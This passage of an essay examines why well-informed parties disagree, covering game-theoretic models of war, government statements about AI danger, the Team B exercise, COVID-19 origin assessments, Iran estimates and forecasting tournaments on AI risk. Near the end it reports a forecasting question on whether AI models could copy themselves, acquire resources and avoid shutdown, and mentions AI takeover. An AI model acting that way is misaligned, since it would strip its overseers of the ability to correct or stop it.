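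Their introductory example is a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both then agree to play, the player with the higher number wins one unit from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Alice might think a 4 is worth playing, since it beats three of Bob's six numbers and loses to only two. But Bob can make the same calculation, so he will play only with a 4 or more, and against those numbers Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can at best tie as well. If both hold out for a 6, they can only tie and lose the fee, so neither ever agrees to play.

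The theorem applies the same reasoning to war. It assumes that the two countries have a common prior and reason correctly from their information, and that war is common knowledge when it happens. It also assumes that war causes greater losses than settling and happens only if both countries choose it, and that either country can obtain a settlement instead. The terms of the settlement may depend on the facts but not on how the countries have behaved. Under these conditions, war never happens in equilibrium.

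The proof averages over cells, as the one about bets does. On average over the states in which the countries fight, each must expect at least as much from war as from the settlement. Treat the prize as 1. The countries' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement. Adding the two countries' conditions gives

1 − (the two countries' costs of war) ≥ 1,

which is impossible if war costs anything.

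Fey and Ramsay show that the theorem still holds under some kinds of irrationality, such as ignoring bad news. They also show that any game in which people share a prior but process information badly is equivalent to one in which they reason perfectly from different priors, and vice versa. The incentives are the same in both games, so an observer who sees only how two governments behave may be unable to tell whether they are making errors or started from different priors.

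### Why real crises may not fit the theorem

Slantchev and Tarar objected in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that no country can impose peace on an opponent that prefers war. Suppose two countries have an even chance of winning $100 in a war that would cost each of them $25. War is then worth $25 to each. If a settlement gives the first country $80 and the second $20, the second would rather fight. But in Fey and Ramsay's model, the first country can choose the settlement, and the second has to accept $20.

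Slantchev and Tarar prefer a model in which peace requires an offer that the other side will accept. Suppose the first country holds the whole $100, war would cost each side $10, and the second country may be strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 25% chance. The second country will accept no less than $65 if it is strong and no less than $15 if it is weak. The first country thinks the two cases are equally likely.

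An offer of $65 guarantees peace and leaves the first country with $35. An offer of $15 leaves it with $85 if the opponent is weak, but leads to a war worth only $15 to it if the opponent is strong. At even odds, the $15 offer is worth $50 on average, so the first country makes that offer and runs a 50% risk of war. It would offer $65 only if it thought the opponent was more than about 71% likely to be strong. Slantchev and Tarar call the first country optimistic if it takes this gamble, and the second country optimistic if it is strong. In this model, war happens exactly when both countries are optimistic.

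Fey and Ramsay had already considered models of this type. Once the second country has refused $15, the first knows that the second is strong. The first would then rather pay $65 than fight, but the rules of the game don't allow another offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that, with three or more possible levels of strength, a country can remain optimistic after a refusal. They also show that if a satisfied country could always prevent war by reopening talks, it would never have to concede anything, and its dissatisfied opponent could do nothing about it.

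Slantchev and Tarar also explain why reasoning about bets may not apply to crises. Someone with a strong hand wants to hide it, because otherwise nobody will bet against them. Agreeing to bet therefore reveals confidence, since people with weak hands have no reason to agree. In a crisis, a strong country wants the other side to know it is strong, so that it can get good terms without fighting, and a weak country wants to appear strong for the same reason. Either might show that it is willing to fight, so doing so reveals much less. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that Aumann's theorem has no bearing on whether mutual optimism causes war.

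Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that Slantchev and Tarar had used "optimism" in two senses. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, the second country is optimistic about winning a war, but the first is optimistic that its offer will be accepted. Only one side in the model has private information, and if the other side also has a little, war and mutual optimism no longer coincide.

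Fey and Ramsay also dropped the assumption that both countries must agree to fight. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), they show that countries may then go to war even when both are pessimistic. In a simplified version of their example, the alternative to war is an equal split of $100, and war costs each side $10. Each country has a one-third chance of having a hidden vulnerability. A sound country beats a vulnerable one 65% of the time, and all other wars are even. A sound country therefore has a 55% chance of winning overall, so war is worth $45 to it, compared with $50 from peace. A vulnerable country expects still less from war.

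Now suppose each country expects the other to attack if it is sound and to hold back if it is vulnerable. A country's own decision then matters only if the other is vulnerable, because a sound opponent will start a war anyway. Against a vulnerable opponent, war is worth $55 to a sound country, so it attacks. War breaks out in eight cases out of nine. The same game also has a peaceful equilibrium, in which neither country ever expects the other to attack.

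In *What the Enemy Knows*, Chadefaux adds uncertainty about what the other side knows. Suppose a country is weak and its enemy has secretly found out. The weak country may still bluff, because it does not know that the enemy knows. The enemy may then call the bluff, and the two may fight even though both knew the true balance of power. In a version with two rounds and infinitely many possible types of opponent, Chadefaux finds no peaceful equilibrium that is perfect, meaning free of empty threats.

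Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem is correct for the situation it describes, but Slantchev and Tarar are right that few crises resemble it. Much of the remaining dispute is about how to define mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar's point about bluffing matters more for rival estimates, because an action shows what someone believes only if a person with a different belief would have acted differently.

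### Statements about the danger of AI

A government that is behind in AI may overstate the danger to get its rival to slow down, while one that is ahead may understate it to keep racing and avoid demands for inspections or restrictions. A listener that doesn't know which motive is at work has to discount both warnings and reassurances. Suppose Government B thinks that A either claims an alarm half the times it saw none or hides half of its alarms, and considers the two equally likely. A warning now raises B's estimate from 2.7% to only 4.9%, and a reassurance lowers it to only 1.5%.

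Honest talk should in one way be easier about AI than about dividing territory. Both countries could suffer if people lost control of an AI system, so each has some reason to want the other to understand the danger. On Sobel and Crawford's account, this common interest should make their statements somewhat informative, but less so the more strongly each government wants the other to be the one that slows down.

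The race is weak evidence of what the governments believe. Neither needs the other's consent to keep building AI, so the 2007 theorem doesn't apply. A government may continue because it thinks the risk is low, or because it thinks the risk is high but considers falling behind worse. Its rival therefore can't infer from the race alone that its own estimate of the danger is too low or too high.

Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker and sets aside leaders who gain from a war while others suffer for it, although he considers such cases very important in practice. But estimates of AI risk come from agencies and companies with their own interests. An agency responsible for AI safety may get a larger budget if the danger looks large, while a ministry that promotes the industry may prefer it to look small. A company may play down a risk to avoid regulation, or play it up to make its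 products seem powerful. Some readers suspected the second motive when Hubinger gave his estimate shortly before Anthropic's share offering.

A government can therefore pass on a distorted estimate in good faith. Suppose A's safety agency reports an alarm half the times its test gives none, and A's leaders do not know this. They may sincerely put the risk at 31% when the test gave no alarm. If the leaders also claim an alarm half the times the agency reports none, a rival that knows about both distortions should raise its estimate from 2.7% to only 3.2% when it hears the claim.

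### Telling shading from sincere disagreement

The most direct evidence of shading is a gap between what officials tell a rival and what they tell each other. Historians can identify misstatements in 1914 because they have the cables and the chancellor's remarks to his assistant. Governments rarely see a rival's records in time, and a stolen document may be meant to deceive. But if a government's public estimates match confidential assessments written for people it had no reason to mislead, that is good evidence that the public estimates are sincere.

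If a government's estimate of AI danger falls just after its own companies take the lead, and no new evidence has appeared, its interests are a likely cause. A sincere estimate should stay much the same when the speaker's position in the race changes. Retired officials and those who answer anonymously have less to gain from supporting the official estimate, so their own estimates are a useful comparison.

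A rival can check repeated reports for exaggeration. The alarm test should raise an alarm for 20% of safe systems. If Government A has reported alarms for 60% of the systems that both sides now accept as safe, it may have reported alarms that never happened, or its test may be less reliable than it thought. B could investigate by running A's test on the same systems. If the test again raises alarms for about 60% of them, A's reports were probably honest and the test is unreliable.

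Refusing such a check is weaker evidence. A government that has invented its results will refuse, but so may an honest one that fears revealing what its systems can do. If a neutral laboratory could run the test and report only the number of alarms, an honest government would have much less reason to refuse, so a refusal would be more suspicious. In the Cold War dispute over whether seismographs could detect secret nuclear tests, it was similarly hard to separate technical judgement from motive.

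None of these checks can easily detect the kind of self-deception that Cowen and Hanson describe. Officials who have come to believe what suits their country will write the same estimate in secret as in public, and they may willingly submit to inspection. Their estimates would still tend to err toward their interests, but finding that pattern requires many past estimates whose accuracy is now known, and no such estimates exist for catastrophes that have never happened.

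## Whether analysts with the same files reach the same estimate

If people disagreed only because each had private information, analysts who had read the same files should reach the same estimate. Intelligence services sometimes come close to testing this, when several groups of analysts study the same secret reports and each records its conclusion. Groups did this for Soviet nuclear forces in 1976 and for the origin of COVID-19 from 2021. The United States and Israel have done it to a lesser extent for Iran's nuclear programme, on which they share some intelligence. All three cases are well known because the analysts disagreed, so they can't show how often shared files lead to agreement. But they show what analysts can still disagree about after sharing most of their information.

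### Team A and Team B

In the 1970s American intelligence agencies regularly drafted a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces for the president. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought these estimates understated Soviet progress. In 1976 it persuaded George Bush, who headed the CIA and oversaw the estimates, to let outside experts examine the agencies' data and see whether it supported different conclusions. The main official account of what followed is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

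Team A was the group of civilian and military analysts already drafting that year's estimate, and their views varied widely. Two of the three B Teams studied technical questions and the third studied Soviet aims. "Team B" usually means the third. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members included the retired generals Daniel Graham and John Vogt, and its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked people known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held.

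Team B mainly accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that foreign leaders think as one's own leaders would in their place. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and Team B argued that the agencies had assumed Soviet leaders did too. Team B thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win such a war. It said the agencies relied too much on "hard" data from satellites and other technical sources, and neglected "soft" evidence such as Soviet military writings.

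### Bombers, submarines and shelters

The two sides disagreed about a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, and more about how the Soviet Union meant to use it than about what it could do. Most of the agencies thought it could fly about 2,800 nautical miles and return without refuelling, while a recent CIA study put the distance at 1,850 to 2,100. The CIA stressed its use against Europe and China. Team B replied that every Backfire seen so far could refuel in the air, so it could reach the United States if Soviet leaders wanted it to. Team B expected perhaps 500 of them by early 1984, which seemed too many for targets near the Soviet Union. But it conceded that the Soviet air force had few tanker aircraft and had practised little refuelling.

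The 1975 estimate gave the Soviet navy little chance of learning within ten years to find American missile submarines in the open ocean. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on ways of detecting submarines without sound. It found the lack of any deployed system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing.

Seeing no sign of a system can't make its existence more likely, because an observer is at least as likely to see nothing when nothing is there as when something is. Team B must have based its suspicion on what it already believed about Soviet priorities and spending. Someone who starts out 80% sure that a secret system exists, and thinks American intelligence would miss it nine times out of ten, is still 78% sure after seeing nothing.

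The analysts also did not have all the same files on submarine detection. Team B noted in its report that the US Navy tightly controlled much of the evidence. The team called for a full review by neutral scientists and said that until then it could be certain only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero.

Team B's reasoning about Soviet aims is clearest in its treatment of civil defence. The agencies had written in 1974 that Soviet shelters and evacuation plans could not prevent massive casualties. Team B thought that, if the work continued, Soviet leaders could hold casualties to a level they would accept. It inferred that a government digging shelters on this scale did not expect a nuclear war to destroy its society. But a government that only feared an American attack might dig them too, so the shelters were weak evidence of Soviet aims.

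Even a large new fact did not settle much. Shortly before the exercise, a source who had seen the 1970 Soviet military budget revealed that it was twice the American estimate. Team B took this to confirm that the civilian economy did not really limit Soviet forces. A reader who began with the opposite view could have concluded that the military was straining the economy more than anyone had realised.

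### What argument and later evidence changed

The teams drafted separately and then met for three formal confrontations. The Senate committee found real give-and-take on the technical questions but little on Soviet aims. The agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to argue against famous and articulate opponents, which was a poor way to find out who was right.

One technical question was how accurately Soviet missiles could hit American missile silos. The agencies at first resisted the outside panel's view, but their later estimates generally put the error of the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads at about 400 metres instead of 470. This looks like the convergence that the theory predicts, but it took the agencies further from the truth. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, used Soviet archives to show that American estimates had substantially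 overstated the missiles' accuracy.

The CIA's internal review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), criticized Team B for having "asserted, not documented" its view of Soviet aims, but agreed that mirror-imaging had distorted earlier estimates. The agencies had expected Soviet leaders to be satisfied with rough equality in missiles, though evidence available at the time suggested that they wanted more.

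The intelligence agencies also disagreed among themselves about Soviet aims, without hand-picked outsiders. In a separate estimate that Bush sent out in early 1977, they agreed that Soviet doctrine called for the ability to fight, survive and win a nuclear war, but disagreed over whether Soviet leaders thought this was achievable. Bush warned in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush) to Recipients* that there was very little hard evidence about Soviet objectives for their nuclear forces. The estimate set out both arguments without choosing between them.

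Later evidence mostly counts against Team B on this point. Podvig found strong indications that the Soviet Union never tried to acquire the ability to win by striking first. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* summarises interviews in which former Soviet officials gave a similar account. Almost all said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. The summary also describes a 1968 Soviet defence ministry study, which found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. The study is harder to dismiss than the interviews because it dates from the time, whereas retired officials have reasons to present themselves as peaceful.

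The Soviet Union built almost 500 Backfire bombers, according to The Space Review, but production ran into the 1990s and the aircraft were used for medium-range bombing and attacks on ships. Team B was about right on how many would eventually be built, but wrong on when and probably wrong on what they were for.

Some people still defend Team B. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* argued that some of the faults the team identified still affect American assessments. An encyclopedia entry, *Team B*, quotes one writer who thinks Russian sources have proved the team "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". Opening the archives has evidently not ended the dispute among the people who read them.

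Different priors explain this case best. The organisers more or less chose Team B for its priors, and the two sides conceded points where measurements could settle a question but not where they had to guess what Soviet leaders believed. Those priors also affected how each side read evidence such as the shelters, so the second and third accounts of disagreement are hard to separate here.

Politics may also have played a part. In the Senate report, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for an effort to force a bleaker estimate. Team B suspected the official drafters of playing down the threat to suit arms control talks, although the internal reviewers thought the low forecasts of the 1960s had ordinary analytical causes. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered complaints like Hart's by saying that people with a different view were the obvious choice for testing the official one.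 That is reasonable if the aim was to find the best case against the official estimate, but it means the exercise can't show what a fresh group of analysts, chosen without regard to their opinions, would have concluded from the files.

### The origin of COVID-19

There was no such selection when American intelligence agencies assessed how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them, published the results in August 2021 in *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*. The agencies agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon, that it had probably first infected people by November 2019, and that Chinese officials had not known of it before the outbreak. But after examining all the available intelligence, they disagreed about whether it came from an infected animal or a laboratory incident.

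CBS News' *Intelligence agencies unlikely to find origins of COVID-19 without cooperation from China* reports that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint estimates, favoured a natural origin with low confidence. One agency, later identified as the FBI, favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three others could not decide.

Two agencies have since changed their public positions. In 2023 the Energy Department moved from undecided to favoring a laboratory origin, with low confidence, in response to new intelligence, according to ProPublica. The CIA was still undecided that June because both explanations relied on significant assumptions or faced conflicting reports, according to an official report quoted by 21st Century Chronicle. In January 2025 the CIA also favored a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reports that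 this change was not based on new intelligence, so it must have come from a new reading of what the CIA already had.

| Position | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural origin, low confidence | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | The same | The same |
| Laboratory, moderate confidence | FBI | FBI | FBI |
| Laboratory, low confidence | None | Energy Department | Energy Department, CIA |
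| Undecided | Three, including the CIA and the Energy Department | CIA and one other | One |

Unless an agency has moved without announcing it, the positions in the last column are where they stand in late 2026.

### What a confidence level means

In *Iran* (2007), a published estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, the agencies distinguished confidence from probability. A probability describes how likely a claim is, while a confidence level describes the quality of the information behind the judgment. High confidence means good information, or a question that allows a solid answer, though the judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible but not good enough or well enough corroborated to justify high confidence. Low confidence, as Fortune explains, suggests that the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory.

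Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the probability of heads at 50%, but with different confidence. A run of ten heads should change the newcomer's estimate much more.

These labels don't show how far apart the agencies are. Under their published standards, "likely" covers probabilities from 55% to 80%. If one agency puts a laboratory origin at 55% and another puts a natural origin at 55%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 would move one agency to the other's position. If both probabilities are 80%, the ratio would have to be 16. The CIA's change in 2025 could have been a step from 50% to 55%, though newspapers reported it as a change of sides.

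### Why the agencies still differ

The missing numbers do not explain how agencies with a common prior could disagree. The joint reports set the agencies' positions side by side, and all the agencies read them, so it is close to common knowledge that some put a laboratory origin above 50% and others put it below. People with a common prior who update correctly cannot disagree in this way even if they don't know each other's exact figures, as in Cowen and Hanson's example of John and Mary arguing about a car.

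ODNI said the agencies disagreed mostly because they differed in how they weighed intelligence reports and scientific papers, and in how they interpreted the gaps in both. This is the third account, in which people read the same evidence differently. For example, an agency that distrusts data released by Chinese officials will give a likelihood ratio close to 1 to any scientific finding that depends on those data.

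ProPublica adds that the FBI and the Energy Department reached the same conclusion for "different reasons". If each had found the other's reasons persuasive and independent of its own, both should have become more confident. The Energy Department's confidence stayed low, which suggests that it gave the FBI's argument little weight. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the two agencies as endorsing the same argument.

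Different priors could produce much the same pattern. Analysts may start with different views of how often laboratories leak viruses compared with how often animals infect people. Nobody has published the agencies' starting estimates. The Energy Department's change also suggests that private or missing information mattered. The most useful records may be in China, where no American agency can read them.

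Officials have also accused each other of political pressure. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, a former director of national intelligence, accused Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious disease scientist, of steering the agencies away from a laboratory origin (Washington Examiner, *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*). Her accusation isn't proof, because she is a party to the dispute, but if it is true, the agencies that favoured a natural origin were less independent of one another than they seemed.

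The CIA changed its judgment in an assessment that the Biden administration and the agency's previous director had requested. John Ratcliffe, President Trump's new director, ordered its release two days after being sworn in, which raises suspicion of political influence in the other direction. The timing shows that politics affected when the public learned of the judgment, but it is much weaker evidence that politics affected the judgment itself.

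Outsiders still can't check most of this. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, describes one of the records that ODNI released in 2026 under a new law in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. In it, analysts found that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the capabilities needed for a leak, but did not conclude that one happened. Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reports that a retired CIA officer disputes ODNI's claim that it cannot release more.

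### Iran and the definition of a weapons programme

Everyone in the COVID-19 dispute agreed on the question they were trying to answer, but American and Israeli assessments of Iran have differed partly over what counts as building a nuclear weapon.

In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) points out, they said they did not know whether it currently intended to. They had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, and moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping the option open.

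In a footnote, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as work on designing and building a weapon, together with secret work on converting and enriching uranium. They left out the enrichment that Iran had declared to inspectors and was openly continuing. Making enriched uranium is usually the hardest part of building a bomb. Someone who counted all enrichment could accept every fact in the estimate and still say that the programme had never stopped.

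The Israeli defence minister, Ehud Barak, responded that Iran had apparently stopped for a time in 2003 but had probably resumed since. The two governments therefore disagreed about a fact, not only about the meaning of a word. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency supported parts of both views. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards, but it found no credible signs of weapons work after 2009.

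American critics could not tell why their own intelligence agencies had changed their minds. Phillips (2008) complained in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* that the published summary left out the evidence. Readers therefore could not know whether the agencies had learned something new or reinterpreted old reports, and they had little reason to move towards the agencies' conclusion unless they already trusted the agencies.

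### American and Israeli assessments in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, far more than ordinary power stations need and close to weapons grade. The American and Israeli governments both knew this from inspectors' reports. In March, Gabbard told the Senate that the American intelligence agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme suspended in 2003. When Israel attacked Iran in June, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had begun taking steps to turn its uranium into weapons and might be able to produce one within months.

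These statements are less contradictory than they sound, because a country can be months from a weapon without having decided to build one. Gabbard was saying that Iran's leader had not made that decision, and Netanyahu was describing how soon Iran could have a bomb.

But they also disagreed about what Iran's recent work meant. The Wall Street Journal reported that Israel had shown American officials intelligence about research on explosive triggers, and that the Americans thought it showed only that Iran was still doing research. A government that had decided to build a bomb would do such work, but so might one that only wanted the option of building one quickly. If governments of the second kind do it half the time, the research can at most double the odds that Iran has decided to build a bomb. An analyst who thinks they rarely do it will find the same report much more alarming.

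Different readings of ambiguous evidence and different definitions together therefore seem to explain the Iranian case best. The two countries also face different dangers. A small country within range might attack over a 10% chance of an Iranian bomb while a large and distant one waits, so different policies do not prove that the estimates differ.

Strategic misstatement is harder to rule out here than in the other two cases. Netanyahu had a reason to stress the danger, because he was justifying an attack and wanted American support. His words may also have differed from his own analysts' views. In July 2026, Al Bawaba's *Netanyahu's Iran victory narrative collapses under Israeli intelligence revolt* reported a bitter dispute over Iran between his office and senior intelligence officials, so "the Israeli assessment" can mean the view of either side.

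The two countries also didn't have the same files. For the 2007 estimate, the American agencies that collected the intelligence had to submit formal assessments of their sources' strengths and weaknesses. Allies often share a report while protecting its source, so the recipient can't judge where the claim came from. A separate dispute shows the difficulty. *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (Banco, Arab News, 2026) reports that American officials received several Israeli warnings of Iranian plans to assassinate the president and could not confirm them independently. It also reports that Israeli officials took some of these warnings directly to senior White House staff. The warnings could still be true, so American officials had to decide how far to trust Israel.

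American assessments have since moved much closer to Israel's public position. In July 2026, Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* reported that the American agencies believed Iran's new supreme leader wanted a nuclear warhead for a long-range missile. This doesn't show that Israel was right in 2025, because Iran had since changed leaders and the attacks may have convinced its government that it needed a bomb. Western officials quoted in The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* judged the risk of a secret weapons effort to be higher than before the first strikes. Once a government has acted on its estimate, later events may result from that action and so be a poor test of whether the estimate was correct.

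## Whether argument brings forecasts of catastrophe together

The analysts who disagreed about Soviet forces, COVID-19 and Iran had much of the same information, but they spent little time trying to persuade one another. Since 2022, researchers have tested the effect of argument more directly by asking people with opposing views of catastrophic risk to argue for weeks or months and give their probabilities before and after.

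Economists had already studied simpler exchanges in the laboratory. McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, compared real people with a model of perfect Bayesians. In the model, everyone acts on private evidence, sees a public summary of what the whole group did, updates and acts again, until the group has pooled everything its members know. Real people behaved roughly as the model predicts but pooled their information incompletely. An experimenter can give people a common prior by telling them all how the evidence was produced. Nobody can do this for people who forecast catastrophes, many of whom have held their views for years.

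### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes 169 participants and 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some participants were experts on these subjects. Others were superforecasters, generalists who had made very accurate short-term forecasts in earlier tournaments.

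Participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each team could read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

Forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot be scored for decades, and if extinction happened, no forecaster would be alive to be rewarded for predicting it. For such questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. This encourages them to consider how other careful people would answer, but they can also score well by predicting a mistake that the others share.

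At the end, the AI experts were still much more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Caused by AI before 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 6.3 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |

Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction from other causes, including nuclear weapons and disease, although the difference was largest for AI. Part of the gap on AI may therefore have little to do with AI.

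Some participants and readers thought the tournament was not a fair test of argument. One participant noticed that discussion in the teams faded over the months. Another admitted that he was unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI, because he had almost forgotten that intelligent people disagreed with him. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were meeting the case for AI risk for the first time, among a dozen other questions.

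### Eight weeks of argument

The institute responded with a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved the concerned participants, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

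An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists, including some from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's beliefs. Moderators led most of these calls and stepped in when the online discussion became combative.

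| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Ratio of the medians' odds | 333 | 208 |
| Skeptics' mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group's mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Ratio of the means' odds | 73 | 68 |

At the start of the study, the concerned group's median was odds of 1 to 3 and the skeptics' was 1 to 999, a ratio of 333. By the end, the medians were 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, a ratio of 208, which is more than a third lower but still very large. In the earlier alarm test, each alarm multiplies the odds by 4. Moving the median skeptic to the concerned group's median would have taken slightly more than four alarms before the study and slightly fewer than four after it. The ratio calculated from the means hardly changed, because both groups' means fell.

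News events accounted for much of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI, which had grown after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as a catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Discussion within the study can therefore explain at most half of these changes. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typing error.

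Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians do not show. The skeptics' first estimates ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, a factor of 30 million, far larger than the gap between the groups. At the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%.

The organisers made convergence less likely by choosing the two groups for their disagreement, and the skeptics had already been through the 2022 tournament without moving above 1%. Each side also had only eleven people, so one or two changes of mind could have shifted its median. The study therefore can't establish how often argument changes minds in general, but it does show that capable people paid by the hour to engage with each other can argue for two months and still differ by a factor of two hundred.

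Scientists who collaborate with their critics report more change in beliefs than this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars said the work had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and about 41% said it was complicated. But many such scholars can run an experiment on the question that divides them, while the forecasters could only argue about a catastrophe that had not happened.

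### Whether they had understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides had not properly engaged with each other, they expected different things in the next few years, they expected different things in the longer term, and their outlooks differed on matters well beyond AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups had engaged poorly with each other. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written about its own view. Both sides knew, for example, that skeptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill every human being, and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to give a very capable AI system safe goals. Seven skeptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Six concerned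 participants were satisfied and three were not.

It would be hard to argue that the skeptics had not heard the case for concern. Some deeper misunderstanding may have remained, because a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing.

### Questions that might change their minds

If the groups disagreed mainly about what AI would do in the next few years, they should agree more about the long-term risk once they knew what it had done. The participants therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the long-term risk. They and the researchers collected about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants made forecasts in about ten minutes for most of these questions and spent about an hour on each of four others.

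For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if it were. The researchers calculated what each participant's estimate of catastrophe should be if the answer were no, since the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to the current one.

The best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

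| | Chance of "yes" | Risk estimate now | If "yes" | If "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Ratio of their odds | | 148 | 199 | 123 |

The researchers combine the two people's chances of a "yes" into a single figure of 22.2%. Weighting the two possible gaps accordingly gives

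0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 percentage points,

about one point less than the present gap. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, the question should remove about 5% of the disagreement between Blake and Yael. Whatever the answer, Yael's odds will still be more than a hundred times Blake's.

Blake and Yael would come closer together mainly by Yael becoming less worried if the testers found nothing. If the testers did find these abilities, the gap in percentage points would grow, as it did after the first shared alarms in the example of two governments with unequal priors. The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake to such a finding, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of it.

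Part of this is arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. A person who is already nearly certain about the larger question therefore cannot expect the answer to any question about the next few years to change their estimate much.

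Other questions would have divided the participants further. One asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The two governments likewise disagreed about what an alarm indicated.

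### Whose opinion counts as evidence

In Aumann's theorem, another person's estimate is evidence. The participants mostly treated estimates that way when they came from people on their own side.

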